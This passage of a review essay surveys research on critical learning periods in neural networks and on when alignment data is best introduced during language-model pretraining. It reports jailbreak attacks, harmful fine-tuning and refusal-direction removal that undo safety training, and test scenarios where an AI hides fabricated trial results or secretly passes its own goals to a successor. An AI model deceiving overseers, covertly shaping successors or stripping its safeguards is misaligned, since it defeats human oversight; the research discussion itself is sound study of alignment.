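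A model can also retain traces of a lost language that its score doesn't show. Issam and colleagues found that in models that started their second language late, the influence of the first language was clearest in the early layers and faded towards the output. Plantinga and colleagues showed that a speech model can keep usable traces in its lowest layers after its ordinary performance has collapsed.

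Constantinescu and colleagues found a hint of something similar. Besides measuring grammar and perplexity, they tested models on a set of English comprehension tasks after some fine-tuning on those tasks. When models lost their English, their scores fell less on these tasks than on the grammar pairs. The models may have relearned English quickly from what was left of it, or the fine-tuning may have taught them enough for the tasks. Testing this would require giving the same fine-tuning to models never trained on English and comparing how fast the two groups learned.

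## Image networks trained first on blurred pictures

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained an image network on blurred pictures for a while and then on sharp ones. It never became as accurate as a network trained on sharp pictures from the start. This experiment brought the idea of critical periods into machine learning. Networks that started a second language late, by contrast, mostly learned it well.

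The idea came from medicine. A child with a cataract gets only a blurred image from the affected eye. Even after surgeons remove the cataract, the child may never see sharply with that eye, and the outlook is worse if the cataract developed early or lasted a long time.

### A cataract for a neural network

Achille and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They blurred the pictures by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again, which destroyed the fine detail. Each network trained on blurred pictures for a number of epochs (passes through all the training pictures) and then on sharp ones for another 160, so every network saw the same number of sharp pictures no matter how long it had trained on blurred ones.

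If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much less accurate, with up to three times as many errors as one that had never seen blurred pictures. But a longer blur also ends later, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the blur's length from that of its timing. A second experiment gives better evidence for a critical period, because the blur always lasted 40 epochs and only its starting point varied. The blur did the most harm when it started at around epoch 30, when accuracy would normally have been rising fast. Once accuracy had levelled off, the same blur did little or no lasting harm.

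The curves look much like those from kittens. When researchers kept one of a kitten's eyes closed from birth, the kitten saw worse with that eye the longer it had stayed closed. Closing an eye for 10 to 12 days did the most harm at a particular early age. Only the shapes of the curves are comparable, because nobody knows how many training epochs correspond to a week of a kitten's life. The kittens also had a second, normal eye, while the network had only one source of pictures.

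### Why upside-down pictures did no harm

Early training on upside-down pictures had almost no lasting effect, and the network soon recovered once the pictures were back to normal. The same was true of shuffling the labels so that, for instance, the network had to call every cat a truck. Similarly, even adults get used to goggles that invert everything they see.

An upside-down cat still has edges, fur and whiskers, so a network can learn to detect these and later change only how it combines them. Blurring removes fine detail such as whiskers, so a network trained on blurred pictures can't learn to detect it. Achille and colleagues examined the first layer of their networks, which responds to simple patterns. In a normal network, many of the detectors in this layer responded to fine detail. A network that got sharp pictures too late had only detectors for smooth, coarse patterns, and further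 training did not add the missing ones.

Replacing the pictures with random noise did less harm than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about cats or trucks. The researchers attribute this to the network learning from blurred pictures that pictures have no fine detail, whereas it learns nothing about pictures from noise. Similarly, the sound categories of a first language interfere with learning new sounds.

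### Measuring information in the weights

To find out what changed inside the networks, Achille and colleagues measured Fisher information. This is the importance score *F* from the penalty method in the language experiments. For a single weight *w*,

*F* = average of (change in log *p* per unit change in *w*)²

where *p* is the probability of an answer drawn from the network's own predictions. If the log probability changes at a rate of 2 for one picture and 0 for another, *F* is (4 + 0) ÷ 2 = 2. Adding up *F* over a layer gives a rough measure of how much the network relies on that layer.

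The total rose quickly early in training and then fell, even as accuracy continued to improve slightly. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell at about the same time. Networks trained on sharp pictures relied mostly on their middle layers, while those trained on blurred ones came to rely on the top layers. The middle layers could still take over if the blur ended early, but if it ended late, the balance between layers hardly changed again. Achille and colleagues call this a loss of "information plasticity" and suggest that critical periods in animals might also come from the way learning proceeds, and that the biological changes that close the window might be a consequence.

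The layer results fit this explanation well. The match between total Fisher information and sensitivity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers fitted one curve to the other with three adjustable constants, which makes it easy to match two curves that each rise and fall once.

### The same effect in a much simpler network

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) looked for the simplest network that would show the effect. Each layer of a deep linear network only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. Stacking these layers doesn't let the network compute anything a single layer couldn't, but it changes how the network learns.

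One of their networks had two pathways, like two eyes. With a single number as input and two layers in each pathway, it would compute

output = *a*₁*a*₂*x* + *b*₁*b*₂*x*

The size of each update to *a*₁ is proportional to *a*₂, so a pathway with larger weights learns faster. If the researchers block pathway *b* early, pathway *a* grows and learns the whole task. By the time they unblock *b*, there is hardly any error left for it to learn from. Blocking *b* late has little effect because both pathways have already learned their share. The imbalance between the pathways was greater when they had more layers.

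In this experiment the network's final output was correct whichever pathway produced it. To see whether early training could also do lasting damage to accuracy, Kleinman and colleagues had networks fill in a 100 by 100 table of numbers with most of the entries missing. Recommendation systems do the same when they predict a person's ratings of unseen films. The missing entries can be worked out because each row is a mixture of a few underlying patterns. The networks trained first on a table with ten patterns and then on one with five, seeing 2,000 of the 10,000 entries each time.

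Networks with two or three layers that had trained too long on the first table filled in the second one less accurately, even after 30,000 further epochs. They had kept some of the surplus patterns. The mathematics shows why depth matters. Other things being equal, the strength *s* of a pattern in a network with *D* layers changes at a rate proportional to

*s*^(2 − 2/*D*)

With one layer, the exponent is 0, so strong and weak patterns change equally fast. With three layers, it is 4/3, so a pattern a tenth as strong as another changes about 22 times more slowly. Patterns the network learned first therefore have a large advantage.

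The damage disappeared when the networks were trained on 3,000 or 4,000 entries instead of 2,000. With few entries, many different tables fit the data, and early training influences which one the network learns. With more entries, only the right table fits. Starting with a simpler table of two patterns also did no harm. So early learning in these networks lasted only under certain conditions, and enough later data could overcome it.

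### Restarting the learning rate

The original experiment has a weakness that affects how much it can say about critical periods. The learning rate started at 0.05 and fell by 3% every epoch. After 100 epochs of blurred pictures it had shrunk to

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

of its starting value. A network that saw its first sharp picture at that point was making updates about a twentieth as large as those of a network that had sharp pictures from the beginning. All the networks saw equally many sharp pictures, but they did not have the same chance to learn from them.

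To check whether the falling learning rate caused the critical period, Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment with a constant rate. The critical period was longer but still there, so a falling rate is not necessary for the effect. However, the constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the original starting rate, so the updates may have been too small for the network to recover.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tested this. He first reproduced the lasting loss of accuracy, using a similar network and the same 3% decline in learning rate per epoch. He then reset the learning rate to its starting value when the sharp pictures began, and the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The higher the rate after the reset, the better the network recovered. Setting it to 0.001 lowered accuracy for networks whose blur had ended after 20 or 40 epochs,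 because their rate would otherwise still have been about 0.054 or 0.030.

Pawlak also trained networks on 1,000 sharp pictures, about 2% of the collection, before giving them the rest. This did more harm than blurring, but resetting the learning rate removed the harm completely.

These results seriously challenge the idea that a network's critical period ends permanently. They also fit the language experiments. Constantinescu and colleagues raised the learning rate again before training on the second language, and Plantinga and colleagues trained speech models without learning-rate decay. Neither group found that a late start did lasting harm to the second language. But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Kleinman and colleagues kept it constant and still found lasting effects in deep networks with little data.

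A reset may also leave damage that doesn't show in overall accuracy. When Pawlak at first blurred the pictures in only some classes, the finished networks often mistook pictures from the other classes for one of the blurred classes, though their overall accuracy could still be high. He found this damage harder to detect and less responsive to changes in the learning rate.

Estimates of the sensitive phase's length also vary widely. *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance* (2025) lists figures from 10–20 to 25–100 epochs for CIFAR pictures, and 30% to 50% of the training run for language models. Some of this variation is expected because the studies measured different things. Still, a phase whose length depends this much on the measure and the training settings is unlike one that ends at a fixed age.

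### Learning two thousand tasks in a row

Even without a fixed window, networks might learn less well the longer they train. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave image networks thousands of small tasks one after another, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a fall in accuracy on new tasks would mean the network was getting worse at learning. This decline in the ability to learn is a separate problem from catastrophic forgetting.

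The networks got up to 88% of test pictures right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which can learn only very simple distinctions. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports a drop from 89% to 77%.

Pawlak's remedy is unlikely to be enough here. In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues taught a network to recognise 100 classes of picture, adding five at a time and continuing to train it on the old ones. They reset the learning rate with each addition, but the network still ended up 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100 classes. Many of its units (the simple elements that make up each layer) had become almost inactive.

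The researchers could prevent the loss of plasticity by resetting a few of the least-used units to random starting values during training. In one layer of the 100-class network, this meant resetting about one unit every 200 updates. The networks then kept learning well, apparently for as long as anyone trained them. The loss is a poor match for a critical period, which should come early and end at a particular stage. Plasticity had faded gradually, usually after a great many tasks, and a small change to the training method preserved it.

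### Do language models lose plasticity?

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) describes a similar test on language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent individual tokens. The models trained on eight languages in turn, for 5 billion tokens each, and then started again with the first. After every round, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it improved. They then discarded the copy so that Vietnamese would be new to the model each time.

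At first, all but the smallest models got better at learning Vietnamese, presumably because other languages are useful preparation. Then every model slowly got worse. This decline was small, and differences between the languages trained on just before the test often hid it. It also occurred when the models trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt switches between languages did not cause it. A declining learning rate did not cause it either, because the rate was constant apart from a short rise at the start of each stage.

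Larger models held out longer. The researchers estimated the number of 5-billion-token stages before the decline begins as

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.83

where *P* is the number of weights. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the formula gives about 360 stages, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with seven billion it gives about 9 trillion. Developers already train models for longer than that. Llama-3-8B, for example, trained on 15 trillion tokens. But these predictions extend the formula far beyond the largest model tested, and they say when the decline starts, not how much it matters.

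### Longer pretraining can make a model fragile

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) examines how longer pretraining affects later fine-tuning, by comparing copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, copies with more pretraining always did better. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on some standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. It did no better than a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues did not see this decline in a 7-billion-weight model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

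The proposed explanation for this is that longer pretraining makes a model's early learning more fragile rather than more entrenched. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models caused those with more pretraining to lose more of what they had learned. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and it did more damage to the old abilities of models that had trained for longer.

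Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, blame much of this on the declining learning rate. They rely on the idea of sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from a good setting. Suppose the loss depends on one weight *w* as ½*sw*², where *s* is the sharpness. Each update then gives

new *w* = *w* − η*sw* = (1 − η*s*)*w*

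If η*s* is greater than 2, every update overshoots by more than the last one, and training can't settle there. A learning rate of 0.1 rules out any *s* above 20, and a rate of 0.01 rules out any above 200. A lower rate lets the weights settle in much narrower valleys, where a later change of the same size does more harm. Language models have billions of weights and use more complicated updates, so the formula is only a rough guide to them.

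Rofin and colleagues found the expected pattern in SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model whose developers kept the learning rate steady for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall and then rose steeply, and copies saved from then on forgot more when fine-tuned. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. The falling rate also can't explain everything, because Springer and colleagues' small models were more fragile after more pretraining, even though the rate fell to zero in every run, however long.

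They estimate sharpness by adding a little noise to all the weights and measuring how much the predictions change. When the noise is small, this change is proportional to the total Fisher information that Achille and colleagues measured. That total fell late in training in the image networks, as they became harder to reorganise, but rose in the language models, as they became easier to disrupt. If high Fisher information indicates that a network is easy to change, then lowering the learning rate leaves a language model easier to change at the end of pretraining, provided that fine-tuning uses large enough updates.

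Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, because they chose the learning-rate schedule themselves. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, some with a falling learning rate and some with a constant one. The constant-rate models predicted text less well after pretraining, but after fine-tuning they beat the best of the others by 0.3 points at the smaller size and 1.1 at the larger. The advantage remained when the researchers added a midtraining stage. They tried many fine-tuning rates for each model, so an unsuitable rate is unlikely to explain the result. But the differences are modest, and the smaller one could be due to chance.

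### Does early data harm small models more?

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, use the term "primacy bias" for harm that early data does to later learning. They trained small image networks of different widths on pictures with random labels, then continued with a long stage in which three quarters of the updates used the correct labels. Narrow networks ended up clearly less accurate than equally narrow ones that had started with the correct labels, but the difference almost disappeared in wide networks.

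The narrow networks had mostly lost the random labels by then, but the early training was still doing harm. Harwani and Zheng also found that narrow networks used more of the same units for both tasks, while wide ones had spare units. This would explain why size helps, although they tested it only in these simple networks.

Harwani and Zheng found that the effect persisted in language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. For the first half of training, they trained each model on either English or other material (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). In the second half, every model got three parts English to one part of the other material. At every size, models that had started with the other material ended up worse at predicting English. Harwani and Zheng gave larger models more data, and they argue that this left even the largest with little spare capacity.

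The learning rate was constant after a short warm-up, so it does not explain the difference. The amount of English might. They also tested a remedy they call exposure therapy, which replaces 30% of all updates with English text from a fixed set, and it too changes the amount:

| Training | English in first half | English in second half | English overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English first | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
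| Other material first | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Other material first, with exposure therapy | 30% | 82.5% | about 56% |

The models that started with English were trained on more than twice as much English as the others. Harwani and Zheng say that each half of training was largely long enough for the models to stop improving, in which case the extra English would matter little. That is hard to believe of the largest model, which processed about 1.4 billion bytes of text in total, or 1.4 bytes per weight. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight, and a token is usually several bytes. The smallest model had about 2.9 bytes per weight, so the amount of data did not grow in proportion to model size.

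Exposure therapy improved the models' English and their average performance across English and the other material. But it also gave them 50% more English and a more even mix of the two, which could account for both improvements. When Constantinescu and colleagues kept the amount of English equal, models that started English late did no worse.

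## Values taught from the start of pretraining or only near its end

Most experiments on early learning in networks concern languages or pictures. Minder and colleagues ran the closest test of the claim about behaviour by teaching models a set of values either from the start of pretraining or only near its end.

The researchers started from a constitution, a written list of guidelines for an assistant. A second language model used it to write a short first-person reflection on part of a training document, citing any articles that applied. The researchers inserted these reflections into about a tenth of the training documents. Half of the text in those documents came from ones that a classifier had marked as harmful, and half from ordinary ones. A special marker before each reflection signalled that the assistant was speaking. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up only about 0.55%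 of the training text.

The main experiment used five models, each with 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens. One model got the reflections throughout pretraining. Another trained on ordinary documents first and got all its reflections in midtraining. A third got them in both stages, and two comparison models got none. All five then had the same post-training.

The researchers showed the late model the annotated documents a second time but computed the loss only on the reflections, so that it learned from exactly the same tokens as the early model.

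### Early teaching changed choices, late teaching strengthened refusals

The researchers wrote a multiple-choice test in which only one of four answers complied with the constitution. The models trained on reflections from the start did best. On the harder questions, the model taught early scored about 14 percentage points higher than the one taught late, and late teaching made little difference.

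Another test used moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and can either report them or hide them so that patients keep getting the drug. The test counts hiding them as the risky choice because it involves deception. The early model made risky choices about 19 points less often than the late model and about 18 points less often than a model with no reflections, so late teaching had essentially no benefit on this test. The early model's answers also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the late model's ranked learning and creativity highest, as the comparison models' did.

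The order reversed when the researchers tried to get the models to comply with harmful requests, using eight sets of attacks that included role-play, persuasion and automatically optimised strings of text. All the models trained with reflections resisted better than the comparison models, but those given them in midtraining resisted best. The researchers suggest that recent exposure strengthens the refusals a model then learns in post-training.

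When the models were smaller, with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, the early model beat the late one on the dilemmas by only about 4 points. Minder and colleagues take the growth from 4 to 19 points as a sign that early teaching will matter more in larger models. But they compared only two scales, and the larger model also trained on more tokens per weight, about 167 compared with 59. They also acknowledge that their results come from one random seed, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

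Small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely, so the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the possible answers to a dilemma. They shuffled the options to cancel out any preference for the first one. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.04 and "B" 0.03, the test counts this as choosing "A", even though the model would most likely start its reply with something else. The scores therefore describe leanings and might not predict what a model would do.

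### What else differed between the early and late models

The early model got its reflections throughout training, and no model got them only in the first half. The experiment therefore shows that a late start was worse for values, but it can't show whether or when a window for learning them closes. A model that started getting reflections halfway through might have done as well as the early model.

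The late reflections also moved the weights less than most of the early ones did, because the learning rate falls during midtraining. In Pawlak's image networks, raising the learning rate again removed nearly all the harm from a bad start. Minder and colleagues did not try this. The late reflections did strengthen refusals, so the updates were large enough to change some behaviour, but perhaps too small to change the model's leanings in a dilemma.

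A side experiment with the smaller model suggests another possible cause. The researchers gave it reflections from the start but did not train it to predict the harmful documents. Its score on the constitution test was close to that of a model without reflections. The late model had trained on the harmful documents earlier, but for it too, they were only context while it learned the reflections. Learning a document and its reflection together may help, at any stage of pretraining. Training the late model to predict both together would test this.

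### Persona binding

Minder and colleagues explain the early advantage in terms of personas, which they define as the traits and values that stay the same across everything one speaker writes. In their view, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many personas, and post-training makes one of them, or a mixture, into the assistant. Reflections included from the start of pretraining add a well-behaved persona to those the model can imitate. Post-training then has to attach the assistant to that persona, a step they call persona binding.

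Binding depended on the post-training examples. The researchers had normally rewritten the replies in these examples to include the same kind of first-person reflection. When they kept the prompts but used the original replies, early teaching no longer gave an advantage on the dilemmas. A developer who had used only the original replies would have concluded that early teaching had no effect on the model's choices. Similarly, the Korean adoptees in the Netherlands showed their advantage only after some practice.

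In another experiment, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited that article about 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while a model without reflections never cited it. The early model must have learned about the article in pretraining and carried that knowledge over into its role as an assistant. This is good evidence that pretraining can shape an assistant directly, but the experiment didn't include the late model, so it provides little evidence about timing.

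Raising the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60% had little effect on the constitution test or the dilemmas. The researchers conclude that pretraining determines a model's values. However, the safety examples mainly taught refusals, so there is no reason to expect them to change how a model weighs truthfulness against care. A stronger test would use an equally large set of late examples about values.

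### Character traits that appear early and keep changing

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for personas inside a model as it trained. (Viktor Moskvoretskii and Robert West worked on the reflection experiment too.) They used saved copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. They had each copy write about a character who was, for example, cruel, and then about a harmless one. They averaged the model's internal activity in each case and subtracted:

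direction for "evil" = average activity in cruel text − average activity in harmless text

Adding this direction to the model's activity while it writes makes the text crueller. The researchers could extract working directions after 0.22% of pretraining, though the one for humour was still weak at the end. Directions from very early copies of the model also worked on the fully post-trained assistant.

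The directions kept changing, so this may not be entrenchment. The earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their final versions, or an angle of about 73 degrees. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be nearly 90 degrees apart, so the early and final directions are clearly related but far from identical. In a second model, Apertus-8B, "evil" directions from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

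A model can have a direction for cruelty without behaving cruelly as an assistant, because it needs to distinguish cruel from kind writing to predict text. In OLMo-3, the "evil" and "sycophantic" directions became less effective when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, a late stage of post-training. Late training can evidently weaken a trait considerably without removing it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that pretraining is the natural place to shape personas, but they did not change the pretraining data, so they can't show that an early change would work better than a late one.

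### After further training on chemistry

Minder and colleagues trained each of their models on 60,000 chemistry examples to see which behaviour would survive fine-tuning. All the models got worse on the constitution test and the dilemmas, but the two that had reflections from the start of pretraining still did better than the others.

The chemistry training greatly weakened the models' refusals. In one set of plain harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and early teaching gave no clear protection. The researchers then repeated the training with 3,000 safety examples from post-training mixed in, equal to 5% of the chemistry set. This replay brought the success rate back to about 2% for every model and restored most of the lost performance on values.

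After chemistry training, the models could no longer reliably answer with a single letter, so the researchers began the answer for them. This makes it hard to measure exactly how much each model lost, but the early and late models can still be compared.

Values also held up better than refusals when the researchers removed the direction in a model's internal activity that produces refusals. All the models then complied with many more harmful requests, and those with reflections lost the most protection. But the models with early reflections still scored highest on values. So early teaching seems to have changed something other than the tendency to refuse, and a developer who measured only refusals would have missed this change.

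### Safety data begun after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

To test whether a critical period ends, researchers need to start the same training at different points. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 600 billion tokens. Three models trained only on text classed as safe until 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. The researchers then added versions of harmful text that explained the danger, along with examples of polite refusals. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout.

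In some experiments they also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages, so that the models would learn to predict it near such text. They then generated text in two ways. With ordinary sampling, the model picks each token at random from the ten most likely. With tag filtering, the model writes ten continuations at once, and the program repeatedly discards the half to which the model assigns the highest probability of leading to the warning tag.

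The best starting point depended on the test:

| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, tag filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Attacks with optimised strings | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Starting immediately was therefore best when the program could use the warning tags, except against optimised attacks. Without the tags, a delayed start was usually better. An early start made it easier for a simple classifier to separate safe from harmful text using the model's internal activity, and it made models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests under ordinary sampling. But the results for ordinary sampling also show that a model that represents harm more clearly does not necessarily refuse more often.

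The table only partly supports the claim that starting earlier is simply better, though later papers have cited this study for it. Minder and colleagues write that "earlier safety interventions produce more robust models", and another group, whose work on early exposure is discussed below, cites the study similarly. The table also fits poorly with a strict critical period. If models had to learn about safety at the very beginning, starting at 20% should not have beaten starting at 0%.

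The experiment also varies timing and amount together. Starting the safety data at 0% gave the model 600 billion tokens of training on a mix that included it, compared with 480 billion for a start at 20% and 240 billion for a start at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter as well because more safety data did not consistently produce safer models. Amount alone could also explain that pattern. If timing had no effect and protection peaked at around 350 billion tokens, starts at 20% and 60% would still beat both a start at 0% and no safety data.

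### More teaching or earlier teaching?

In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues inserted a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after roughly every hundred words of training text, so that a model would learn to check its own writing. Their main models had 1.7 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Models trained to do this in both pretraining and post-training recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for models trained to do it only in post-training. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmful answers, those that had learned to check only in post-training also stopped checking much sooner.

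But the models that saw verdicts during pretraining had seen far more of them, probably hundreds of millions. The same number of verdicts near the end of pretraining might have worked just as well. Li and colleagues suggest that, for larger models, adding verdicts only to a later part of pretraining might keep much of the benefit.

The protection also relied on the developer's help during fine-tuning. The researchers mixed a few of their own examples into the new data and prompted the model to begin each reply with a verdict. Without these two measures, the success rate of harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning rose from 7% to 79.5%, and even after harmless fine-tuning it rose from 0% to about 21%.

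### Stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, included late training with a small amount of data, and it worked rather well. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more in midtraining. They mixed in invented articles, stories and research papers in which an AI system faces a serious choice and behaves well. Other models got documents in which the AI behaves badly.

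They then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of invented situations. One question asks how an AI would design its successor. It could pass on the goals that its developers specified, or secretly pass on its own. The figures below show how often models chose the harmful action:

| When the model got the documents | Good AI: before post-training | Good AI: after | Bad AI: before post-training | Bad AI: after |
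|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout | 9% | 13% | 51% | 27% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 67% | 45% |
| Last 1% of training | 1% | 15% | 74% | 46% |

Before post-training, documents shown later in pretraining had a larger effect in both directions. After post-training, the model that saw good examples throughout pretraining did best, but the model that saw them only in the last 1% of pretraining was just two points behind. When the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the two were practically equal, at 9.3% and 9.4%.

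The model with good examples throughout had also trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of them, eleven times the 500 million each late model had, and its advantage was two points at most. Of the two late models, the later one did better after post-training. Its documents were also much more concentrated, making up half of its last billion tokens, compared with about 1% of the other's midtraining mix.

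The results for documents about bad AI are hard to reconcile with a critical period, because early learning was easier to correct than late learning. After post-training, a model trained on these documents throughout pretraining chose harmful actions less often than a model trained without them. Adding the same kind of material only late in pretraining left a lasting increase in harmful choices. Tice and colleagues don't have a full explanation, but they suggest that early examples may help a model recognise bad behaviour, which would make that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training.

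The learning rate may help explain why late teaching worked better here than in Minder and colleagues' dilemmas. Tice and colleagues raised it back to three quarters of its original peak at the start of midtraining, and again for the last 1% of training. In Minder and colleagues' midtraining, it was falling. The two experiments also taught different things, so this remains a guess. Tice and colleagues wrote their documents around the situations in one set of questions, but the models with good examples ranked in the same order on a second set, for which the team had written no documents.

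The researchers fine-tuned finished models on more than 700 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. The rate of harmful choices stayed roughly where post-training had left it, and they found no drift back towards the models' behaviour after pretraining. They trained only one model per condition, though, so small differences between the schedules may be due to chance.

### An advantage that appears only after later training

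Early teaching can also make what a model learns more durable, even when it doesn't improve the model's initial performance. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested this with ordinary skills instead of values in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained their main models, which had 135 million weights, on about 10 billion tokens of web text. They then trained the models on text about music until they stopped improving, and finally on chemistry, which made them forget some of the music.

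Some models had already seen part or all of the music text, mixed into their pretraining data. Right after the music training, they were hardly any better at predicting such text than the other models, but after the chemistry training they were clearly better. A developer who compared the models only before the chemistry training would have missed this difference.

The models with early exposure had seen more music text in total, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the total held fixed. Every model now saw each piece of music text exactly once, either in pretraining or in the later music training. Moving more of the text into pretraining made the models worse at first, because less remained for the music training, but they then forgot less.

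Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split of the music text lies between the extremes. This makes sense for a developer who wants good performance both now and later. Their account is less clear for retention alone, because they also report that retention kept improving as more of the text moved into pretraining, which would favour putting all of it there.

They explain the protection with a two-layer linear network, like the ones in which Kleinman and colleagues found critical periods. Each weight's updates depend on the size of the other, so a feature useful only for music can't develop if both its weights are zero. Music training then has to alter features that other tasks also use, and later chemistry training overwrites them. But if a fraction α of pretraining is about music, and the music-only feature has strength β in music text, its effective strength in the mixture is αβ.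 The network learns the feature in pretraining if αβ is above a threshold. With a β of 50 and a threshold of 0.4, for example, a mixture with 1% music is enough, since 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. Chemistry text never activates the feature, so chemistry training doesn't change it.

Here early learning lasts because later training doesn't act on it, and the network can still change as much as before. The model assumes that chemistry and music share no such features, so it shows how early learning could be protected, but not that it is protected this way in real language models.

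"Early" is also slightly misleading, since the researchers spread the music text through the whole of pretraining. They did not compare music in the first tenth of pretraining with music in the last tenth, so the benefit may come from diluting the music with other text, whatever the timing. In the small models, mixing 1% general text into the music training also reduced later forgetting, which suggests that mixing matters to some extent. In models with 1 billion weights, early exposure had a similar benefit, but mixing general text into the music training helped less.

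### When a late start worked better

Developers often have so little specialised text that they repeat it many times. Researchers mixed 300 million tokens of specialised text, repeated up to 33 times, into 200 billion tokens of pretraining for a model with 1 billion weights, then fine-tuned the model on the same text. This model predicted new text of that kind better than a model given the specialised text only during fine-tuning, with a loss 2.0% lower for music, 1.5% lower for mathematical proofs and 0.8% lower for chemistry.

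The early model had seen the text far more often. But the researchers let the other model repeat the text for as long as that helped, and after about five passes the model started to memorise it and got worse at predicting anything new. A model can apparently benefit from many more repetitions when there is plenty of other text in between. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning helped somewhat but did not close the gap.

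With smaller datasets, the advantage of starting early shrank or became a disadvantage as pretraining went on. The researchers therefore tried adding the specialised text only in the last 20 billion tokens, where it made up 1% of the mix. With 30 million tokens of music text, this late start worked better than any of the mixes used from the beginning, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. With only 3 million tokens, even the late start repeated the text too often, about 67 times.

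The result for 30 million tokens allows a fairly close comparison of timing. The weakest of the early mixes and the late one contained the same amount of music:

0.1% × 200 billion = 1% × 20 billion = 200 million tokens

Both schedules repeated the text about seven times, and the late one did better. The text was also ten times as concentrated in the late schedule, which may have helped, but if a critical period had ended early in training, the early schedule should have done better.

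## Fine-tuning and unlearning that leave earlier learning in place

Developers often discover only after pretraining that a model knows or does something they don't want, and must then change a finished model. If the behaviour disappears after more training, that training may have removed what the model had learned or only hidden it. Developers can't tell which from the model's ordinary answers.

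### Fine-tuned models as stretched springs

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuning mostly covers up what a model learned in pretraining. Further training, they say, tends to move a fine-tuned model back towards its pretrained behaviour. They call this tendency elasticity and use it to explain why a little fine-tuning, sometimes even on harmless data, can undo a model's safety training.

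They measure how well a model fits a set of texts by how far it could compress them. A program can use a model's predictions to store text in fewer bits, because a token the model gave probability *p* takes only about −log₂ *p* bits. A token with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one with probability 1/16 takes 4. The total number of bits is the ordinary training loss in different units, so a model that compresses a text badly also predicts it badly.

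Their theorem concerns three sets of data: a very large one (pretraining), a much smaller one (safety training) and a still smaller one that disturbs the model (later fine-tuning). As the disturbance grows, the model's compression of the first two sets changes in inverse proportion to their sizes:

change for safety data ÷ change for pretraining data ≈ constant × (size of pretraining data ÷ size of safety data)

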